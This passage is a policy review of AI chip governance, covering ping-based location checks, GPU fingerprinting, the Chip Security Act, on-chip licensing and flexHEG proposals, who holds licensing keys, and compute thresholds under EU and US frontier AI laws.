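CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, judges methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It prefers a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a separate IAPS report, reaches much the same view. The findings of IAPS and Avellar, set against CSET's four criteria, look roughly like this:

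| | Verifiability | Accuracy | Security | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping check | Landmark measures the delay itself | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | Good against delay, but depends on the chip's key | Automatic while the chip is online |
| GPS | Regulator relies on the chip's own report | About 3 metres at best | A device costing about $200 can fake the signal | Automatic, but data-centre walls often block the signal |
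| Inventory software | Regulator relies on the operator's records | Individual server, if the records are true | Operator can switch it off or misreport | Automatic |
| Video inspection | Inspector sees only what the camera shows | Individual server, if the site is genuine | Operator can stage it or use AI-generated video | Fairly cheap |
| Physical inspection | Inspector sees the chips | Exact | Hard to fake on the day, but chips can move before or after | Slow and expensive |

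A ping check is the least precise of these, but it is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Guangdong. Physical inspection is the most convincing, but BIS is too small to visit every data centre regularly. It makes sense to check every chip by ping and send inspectors only where the replies look wrong.

Avellar points out that ping checks also reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be powered on and connected to reply. This is a serious gap, since smugglers usually divert chips during shipping. A regulator would notice only when a chip failed to come online at its destination. If the smuggler never let the chip connect to the landmarks, the regulator would have to tell it apart from chips that had broken down or that honest owners kept offline.

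CSET expects location verification to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that such systems have "significant shortcomings" that limit their net value, and it thinks the debate has neglected these problems.

Cost estimates have risen. In 2024 IAPS estimated that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The upper estimate of $12.5 million is a quarter of the rent for the 104-day example run, but it covers only the servers. BIS would also need staff to investigate chips that fail the check.

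CSET recommends that BIS let each company choose its own method at first. After a testing period, BIS could either make the best method compulsory or leave the choice open. CSET also wants a single body to know where every chip should be, even after the chip has changed hands several times, and to report any chip that is elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. But CSET wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the landmarks, because a chip designer that ran them would be checking its own customers.

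### Stolen keys and chip fingerprints

The signature shows that somebody holds the chip's key, but not necessarily the chip itself. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap. A smuggler extracts the key with laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam, leaves a copy on a decoy computer in Singapore, and sends the chip to China. The decoy answers in 3 ms with a valid signature. Nvidia's security features are not designed to resist an advanced attacker with physical access to the chip. However, extracting a key is slow, and a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to do it 10,000 times unless all the keys could be obtained from one place.

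Tee and Happel propose instead to identify the chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips. Their program makes the processors inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they do so, which differs slightly from chip to chip. A starting number, or seed, determines the details of the race, and each seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before sale. Later, the landmark would send the chip one of these seeds that had not been used before and compare the result with the record.

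Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they made no errors, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy goes down to 98.5 per cent. The test covered very few chips compared with the hundreds of thousands that a regulator would have to tell apart. They still have to show that fingerprints stay stable as chips age, travel and change temperature, and that nobody can simulate a chip well enough to fake its fingerprint.

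The program's running time is another obstacle. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total delay to get the travel time. A smuggler who made the chip run the program 1 per cent faster, for example by overclocking it, would save 29 ms, more than the round trip between Singapore and Guangdong. The program would have to be far shorter, or its running time extremely predictable, before the fingerprint could replace the key in a ping check. For now, the fingerprint could serve as an additional test of identity during a physical inspection.

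### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version. As CSIS describes the original bill, it covers the high-performance chips in export classes 3A090 and 4A090. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes at length. Its main provisions are:

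- Within one year of enactment, Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable.
- Within the same year, Commerce must issue a rule that obliges companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies get reasonable time to repair the mechanism first.
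- Within two years, Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms. It may then take up to two more years to require them.

If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first mechanisms would be mandatory by December 2027, but stronger ones might not follow until December 2030. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days for the first step.

The act does not require ping checks. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Commerce could also accept facility inspections or company statements. An earlier version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required a mechanism "that permits location verification", so the bill has become looser on this point. This flexibility is consistent with CSET's advice to let companies experiment first. But if Commerce accepted company statements alone,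 the act would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the text requires only "periodic" inspections. An operator that knows the date can bring chips back for the day. Nuclear inspectors add unannounced visits to their scheduled ones to counter similar evasion. The wording does not prevent Commerce from ordering surprise inspections, but it does not require them.

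*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill by November. Like the AI Overwatch and Match Acts, it was still awaiting the final votes on that bill in early December, with few changes, according to Eastland.

### Whether tracking is feasible

Chipmakers have opposed the bill mainly on technical grounds. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies asked Congress for a full feasibility review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that this objection is circular, because the industry demands proof at global scale before anyone may deploy the system at any scale. It points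 to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and to Nvidia's own statement that software for location checks is "technically feasible to develop".

Nvidia seems to have gone further in private. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account is not neutral. But independent experts had already told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was built into Nvidia's chips. The basic method works. The association has a stronger case when it calls the method untested, since nobody has run it on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it.

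Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, raises different objections in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. He argues that law-abiding companies would bear the costs while smugglers worked around the system, and that tracking data would attract attackers. He adds that operators can route pings through proxies. This would defeat a check based on internet addresses, but a proxy cannot shorten the delay that a ping check measures. The worry about attackers applies more to GPS or detailed inventories than to a ping check, which reveals only a chip's rough location. Foreign buyers might still distrust chips that report to an American regulator, and some could turn to Huawei.

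### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that could meet part of the requirement. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips, and formally introduced it in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the operator installs an open-source program on its servers, which collects data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On Blackwell and newer chips, the software also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. It works on the older H100 and H200 without this check.

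Customers could at first decline to install Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due to meet House committees behind closed doors, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will have to provide location data for US government audits. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 deployed GPUs.

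Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or how it will verify locations. If the software only passes on what the operator's servers report, it is closer to inventory software than to a ping check, and a dishonest operator could falsify the data. Nvidia also runs the service itself, whereas CSET recommends that an independent party run it. The requirement does not apply to smugglers who buy through a distributor and never rent out the chips. BIS also cannot determine from a chip's location who is renting it.

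## Limits built into the chips

A ping check can show that a chip has left Malaysia, but whoever has the chip can go on using it. Engineers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions in a chip, its enclosure or its firmware (built-in control software) that report or limit what the chip does. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) for chips that disable themselves when they leave an approved area, detect tampering or reach the end of their licence. They expect this to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, but they do not claim perfect security.

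### Offline licensing

The simplest proposal is a chip that runs only for as long as a regulator has allowed. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. The regulator issues a licence, which is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. The chip then goes through four steps:

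1. When it starts up, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a new licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. It permanently records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. It counts down as it works. At zero it stops and looks for the next licence.

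Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100, it lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) = 5.9 × 10^5 seconds, or just under a week.

The 104-day example run would need 16 such licences for each chip, or 160,000 for the whole cluster. If the regulator learned in the third week that the chips were in Shenzhen, it could stop issuing licences and the run would end within days.

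The chip does not need an internet connection, because the owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. The regulator doesn't have to contact the chip either. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to shut down a chip remotely, since an owner could block any shutdown command.

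An owner might stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that the regulator issue new licences only after the chip has attested that it used the old ones. Recording the serial numbers is difficult because the safest place to store them is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100 and each licence uses one, weekly licences would exhaust them in under two years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to run for about 18 days, and an unauthorised user could keep using the chip for up to that long.

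In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firm could build a proof of concept in three months and deploy the system within a year. The H100 already appears to have the features this needs: signed firmware, protection against reinstalling old versions, and protected memory. He expected the work to be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because licensing does not require detecting what the chip is computing. But someone with smuggled chips has no reason to install the firmware update. Petrie proposed making installation a condition of future purchases, which would work on companies that buy openly. For everyone else, the firmware would have to be installed before the chip left the factory.

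### Spreading the lock across the chip

Firmware licensing relies on a few checks, and an attacker who can alter the hardware may be able to bypass them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into the circuits instead. Each block checks its own licence and does a simple task the chip needs, such as addition or routing data. Without a valid licence, the block stops doing this task and the chip's results become wrong. An attacker would have to disable the licence checks in most of the blocks while keeping their tasks working.

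Each block produces a random number. The regulator signs this number, and the block checks the signature against a public key fixed in the circuit. The main design stores no secret on the chip, so the key theft that threatens ping checks would not work against it.

Petrie puts a block at under 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

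10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors

(4 × 10^8) ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

This treats a share of the transistors as a share of the chip's area. Ansari thinks 40,000 is barely enough once a designer adds protection against voltage glitches and against attackers who measure power use. But even if the blocks were four times as large, they would take up only 2 per cent of the chip, so area is unlikely to stop a chipmaker from adding them.

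To unlock 10,000 chips by disabling half the blocks in each, an attacker would have to make 50 million microscopic edits. Even at an unrealistically fast one edit per second, a single machine would need 19 months. But redundancy does not protect against a design mistake, because every copy of the block would share it. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on the same chip, including one that uses no cryptography and only compares pieces of a long secret with the regulator's copy.

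### A second processor that checks the first

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a way to control what a chip runs, whereas a licence only determines whether it may run. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the proposal. Its flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, put the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with another chip, called the "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going in or out pass through this processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign them. If sensors detect that someone is opening the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also blow fuses to destroy the AI chip. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

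The guarantee processor could measure training compute by issuing receipts. Whenever a chip passed on an intermediate result, such as part of a checkpoint, its guarantee processor would attach a signed record of the computation used to produce that result. The next chip's guarantee processor would add the computation done there. In the example run, the receipts would add up to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer could prove to a regulator that the total was below 10^26 without revealing the exact figure. The count would also stay with a checkpoint if the developer moved it to another cloud provider, which know-your-customer checks can miss. Tracking compute across providers would work only if the second provider's chips also had guarantee processors and rejected checkpoints without receipts.

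Regulators could use the same guarantee processor to enforce rules. It could block any operation that took a run past a compute limit, or require a special licence for very large runs. It could also encrypt a trained model so that only approved devices could run it.

A developer could still evade the limits by doing part of the work on other machines and bringing in the result disguised as training data, a problem that Petrie and colleagues consider open but probably solvable. The device also can't detect how people use its output, so it can't distinguish a search for security flaws by someone who wants to repair them from one by someone who wants to exploit them. Ansari adds that no published work has measured how much a chip slows down when all its traffic goes through a second processor. An attacker who breaks that processor defeats every rule it enforces, whereas Petrie's blocks have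 no such single point of failure.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) believe engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues think a very high standard of physical security could take several years to achieve, so early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras. They expected US export policy to create some of the demand, because the AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, required strong security at certain foreign data centres.

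### Counters and cables

Chips can already measure much of what a regulator would want to know. Ansari cites a report from RAND, an American research institute, which found that the H100 has performance counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic with other chips. Engineers use these counters to find out why a program is slow. A chipmaker could make the chip stop when a counter reaches a maximum set by a licence.

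A cloud provider that could read such counters would no longer have to guess how efficiently a customer used its chip-hours, though it still could not tell whether the customer was training one large model or running many small jobs. Counters are the easiest of these designs to cheat, because firmware can access them and they were not designed to withstand a dishonest owner. Ansari would use them for domestic rules, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and reserve sealed guarantee processors for agreements between rival states.

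Regulators could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to anything outside. On its own, such a group would need about 22 years for the example run. To finish sooner, many groups would have to train together and repeatedly exchange gradients, the proposed adjustments to every weight. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients for the example model is 800 GB. Sending it over a group's outside link at 1 GB per second would take over 13 minutes, while 10,000 chips could process a batch of 16 million tokens in about 10 seconds, so the chips would spend almost all their time waiting. Answering users' questions requires sending far less data. Even 100,000 tokens per second, at four bytes each, is only 0.4 MB per second.

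The 1 GB per second figure comes from a proposal that Ansari traces to a BIS request for comment. He also cites research showing that developers can now spread large-scale training across sites with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. In the example, that would reduce the wait from 800 seconds to 8, and the limit would only roughly halve the speed of training. A regulator could respond with a limit of 10 MB per second, which would still be ample for text. But scientists who run large simulations also need fast links, and Ansari found no study of which limit would stop frontier training without also stopping those scientists.

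### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms, including these, by how close they are to use. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working prototype or product, and a "near-term" one could be built by engineers without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. Some mechanisms appear more than once below because different versions have different ratings.

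| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative providers; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; suspension of cloud customers; export controls; reporting of large training runs; restrictions on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term | Workload classification that resists evasion; know-your-customer checks; location checks by software; chip registries; attestation with commercial technology; limits on cluster size outside the chip; wider controls on chip production |
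| Requires R&D | On-chip metering; private proof of a workload's properties; proof of training; flexHEGs; attestation that resists states; hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval; link limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disablement |

Several of the mechanisms in the third row are the ones a treaty would need most. A government can usually rely on its own cloud companies' records, but it has little reason to trust a rival's, so it would want evidence from the chips themselves. Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured flexHEGs or embedded off-switches, or tested them against physical attack. Physical inspection also suits a treaty and, unlike those two mechanisms, could start immediately. Scher and Thiergart argue that states can often make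 up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and classified projects may be further along.

Petrie forecasts deployment of firmware licensing within a year, while Ansari says it "requires R&D". They differ mainly because they have different opponents in mind. Firmware licensing would stop an ordinary company from running its chips without permission, but Ansari asks whether it could withstand a state with its own laboratories.

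Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and two colleagues that on-chip mechanisms in general would take leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips in use to have them. If a company started in January 2027, the work would be complete between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects governments to lose the leverage to impose such designs by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones, as chipmaking spreads and developers learn to train models across many sites. If the pessimistic date is right, even a company that started now would probably finish too late.

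### When the owner is the attacker

Much of the security in today's chips depends on secure enclaves, isolated areas of a processor that protect code and data even from the machine's operator. They were developed for cloud customers who did not want to expose their data to the cloud company, but a regulator has to worry about an owner who can take the server apart. Enclave makers usually do not promise to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and the RAND report found that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

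Researchers had repeatedly broken Intel's SGX enclaves, mostly through software and side channels such as timing. Physical attacks published in 2025 showed that people with access to a server could also defeat the enclaves in current processors without a state's resources. These attacks also affect AI chips, because a CPU enclave verifies the H100's attestation reports. A regulator therefore should not treat attestation from a machine in a suspect's possession as proof.

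A tamper-proof device would prevent such attacks or destroy itself before they succeeded. A tamper-evident device only has to show afterwards that someone interfered with it, as a broken seal does. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG enclosures to be tamper-proof against states. Ansari considers tamper evidence the more realistic standard and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material.

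Tamper evidence can work under a treaty that lets inspectors in, but it is useless for a smuggled chip in an unknown building, where nobody will check the seal. A licensing system meant to stop smugglers therefore needs chips that resist attack on their own. The resistance need not be perfect, because most companies will not unlock a chip if doing so costs more than renting one legally.

A state could afford to open a few chips in a laboratory but would struggle to open thousands. Ansari considers it more dangerous for a state to insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then contain it. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design. If one chip in a hundred had been altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip, but the inspectors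 would still have to recognise the alteration.

### Who holds the key

The main objection to licensing is that whoever signs the licences has power over everyone who uses the chips, even if the hardware works perfectly. An operating licence affects hardware that a company has already paid for and depends on, whereas an export licence affects what it can buy next. If the key holder stops signing, all the data centres under its control shut down by the time their current licences expire, without any need for an order. A government could use this against a rival in a trade dispute or against a domestic company that had displeased it.

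Nvidia argued against such controls in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which describes a kill switch as a single point of failure and a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device from the National Security Agency that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government abandoned the programme.

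Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing such controls. Some of its argument concerns secret backdoors, whereas Petrie and colleagues want anyone to be able to examine flexHEG designs. Nvidia also lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its chips, but a licensing rule could be confined to data-centre AI chips. The point about a single failure is stronger. A thief who copied the signing key could unlock every chip, and destroying every copy of the key would stop the chips permanently. Petrie recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches, and licences that last for days so that a network failure does not halt work. These measures make an accident or theft less likely, but they do not limit what the legitimate key holder can do.

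Foreign buyers may react to such a switch before it exists. According to Fortune (2025), the Chinese regulator that summoned Nvidia over the H20 was concerned that the chip could be tracked and turned off remotely. Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator as attributing this claim to unnamed "US AI experts". China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also mentions American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. These reports suggest that American proposals alone can give Beijing a reason, or a pretext, to discourage purchases, though they are not evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

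Supporters of location checks have tried to distinguish them from controls that restrict or disable chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites a clause in the 2025 bill that says it must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. The fund adds that a ping check cannot slow or stop a chip. Supporters of offline licensing cannot make the same argument, because offline licensing is designed to stop chips.

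Some proposals split control over licences among several parties instead of relying on a single key. In Petrie's 2024 design, a licence might need signatures from two-thirds of a group of regulators. With nine regulators, a thief would have to steal six keys to forge a licence, but any four regulators could shut down the chips by refusing to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the flexHEG proposal, considers licences that need a signature from only one of several major states. With nine states, all nine would have to refuse before anyone lost access, but one stolen key would be enough to forge licences. In general, if a licence needs k signatures out of n, a thief needs k keys and n − k + 1 refusals stop the chips, so no choice of k protects fully against both theft and abuse.

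The companion report instead proposes that all the participating states would have to approve a new rule for a flexHEG, while a majority could extend the existing ones, so that no single state could make demands by threatening to block an extension. Devices could also always allow some computing, such as work on small clusters or the use of models already judged safe. This would protect ordinary users but leave the same computing power available to anyone with bad intentions. If one state secretly found a way around the rules, it could veto the update that fixed the flaw.

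Petrie and colleagues answer the broader objection by arguing that governments will accept such a system only if they come to see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear weapons. In that case, they say, governments would impose some kind of control anyway, and a shared key would be better than one held by a single power. But by the estimate Ansari cites, the feature would have to go into chips about four years before enough of them were in use. So someone would have to hold the key for years before governments agreed on the danger meant to justify it.

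## Compute thresholds and stop points in training

Until chips can measure and limit the computation they perform, most rules on training depend on what developers report. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies, so it determines which developers a regulator deals with. The regulator's options then depend on the stop points, which are the stages of training at which somebody can demand an evaluation, withhold approval or order a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily halted or delayed training in 2026.

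### From a FLOP count to a duty

A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, because it has already chosen the number of parameters and tokens. The example run uses 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. On 10,000 chips, the example run crosses the threshold on day 29, but the notice is due earlier because the developer knows in advance that it will cross. The developer doesn't need permission to train the model, but it must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

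American lawmakers have mostly set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so the example model would fall below it. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal draft appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

That draft led to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The act has two tiers of developer above the compute threshold. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The penalty in the last column below comes from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section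 by Section* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Company size | Any | Most duties apply above $500 million annual revenue | Most duties apply above $500 million annual revenue | Most duties apply to large developers, outside assessments to very large ones |
| Main duties | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Publish a safety framework, commission a yearly audit |
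| Who counts the FLOP | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | State emergency office receives reports, attorney general enforces | New office in the financial regulator, attorney general enforces | New under secretary at Commerce, private auditors and licensed assessors |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

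The penalties differ more than the triggers. At two dollars per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than 1 per cent of that. The federal fine would grow with time. The 10,000 chips in the example cost $480,000 a day, so a daily fine of $1 million would roughly triple the cost of continuing. For a company with 100,000 chips, it would raise the cost by about a fifth.

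In every column, the developer counts the compute used in training. Ansari found that no jurisdiction had an independent technical way to verify the reported figure or detect an undeclared training run.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the July federal bill, under which outside assessments would start at $5 billion of AI spending over 36 months, according to Kasanmascheff. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new outline would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared by 29 November. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce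 it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both houses.

It is also unclear who would do the checking. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the July bill for giving nearly all responsibility to a new under secretary while specifying almost nothing about the office. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts. Without similar provisions, the government would struggle to hire anyone able to dispute a developer's account of its own model.

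### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute, though an imperfect proxy for risk, is the best available way to decide which general-purpose models deserve closer scrutiny. Compute correlates with a model's ability, a developer can estimate it before training, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Very few companies spend enough on compute to be affected. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to trigger notification and testing, and would base any safeguards on the test results.

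Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to base thresholds on. Small models have repeatedly outperformed larger, older ones. A threshold can also miss abilities that come from outside the main training run, some of which can be quantified.

Take distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Suppose the example model writes 2 trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token:

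2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the student takes

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data as well as to train the model, but the student's total is still only about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the American one. The student will not match its teacher in everything, but its total excludes the compute that produced the teacher's abilities, because the student is a new model and not a modified copy.

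The objection about reinforcement learning is somewhat weaker now that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the compute total. In reinforcement learning, the developer lets the model attempt tasks and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. An early law might have counted only pre-training, the initial training on text. Under the two newer measures, a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train would cross the American threshold after another 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The developer therefore has to keep a running total, and duties can begin months after the main run has ended.

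No such fix exists for compute spent at inference. A user can let a model reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best answer. One answer of 1,000 tokens from the example model takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. A hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each take 8 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 10,000 times as much but still less than six hours of one chip's useful work. The extra compute may produce much better results, but it doesn't change the training total. Evaluators can allow for this by testing a model with a generous inference budget, but they will only test models already flagged for crossing the threshold.

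A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, and a threshold that once covered only the leading developers soon covers those behind them too. Ansari also cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a regulator might instead need to lower the threshold. The Commission can change its threshold in either direction. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary only raise the American one, even though the bill directs that official to consider gains in efficiency.

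Heim and Koessler's argument holds as long as the threshold only selects models for scrutiny and a regulator can add others. In the EU, the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP based on its abilities or its number of users. The American laws in the table give regulators no such power, so they would not cover a capable distilled model.

### Thresholds based on money or ability

Revenue and spending are easier to audit than FLOP, and a limit based on them spares universities and small companies. A rich company also cannot escape such a limit by distilling its models. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A start-up that had raised $10 billion but had no revenue yet would not count as a large developer, whatever it trained. Neither would a company that had spent $300 million in total, although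 it could have afforded two runs of 10^26 FLOP at the example's prices.

Anthropic's draft bill reflects a framework that would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending threshold would bring in a start-up that spends enough on research but has no revenue, though the framework would still leave out a developer that falls below both thresholds.

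A threshold based on measured ability comes closest to what lawmakers care about. A law could impose duties on any model that can carry out a cyberattack without help. But nobody can measure a model before it exists, and a test can miss abilities that better prompting or more inference would reveal. Developers also have a reason to choose easy tests. Ability therefore works better as a condition for moving to the next stage of training than as the test of whom the law covers.

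### Where a training run can be stopped

The first opportunity to halt a training run, and the one that costs least, comes before it starts, when the developer has assembled the data and booked the chips. The regulator knows the planned compute and can ask whether the data includes material such as detailed virology, but it has no model to test. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, based a reporting requirement on hardware. According to Ansari, it covered clusters able to do more than 10^20 operations per second and linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would need less than 12 days for 10^26 operations, so a report on the cluster would give earlier warning than a report on the finished model.

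Evaluators can test checkpoints during pre-training. In the example, they could do so at 10^25 FLOP on day 29 and at 2 × 10^25 FLOP on day 58. Pausing training for a week of tests would waste $3.4 million of rented chip time if the developer had no other use for the chips. A raw checkpoint follows instructions badly, so evaluators would need to give it some further training before testing it, or they would underestimate its capabilities.

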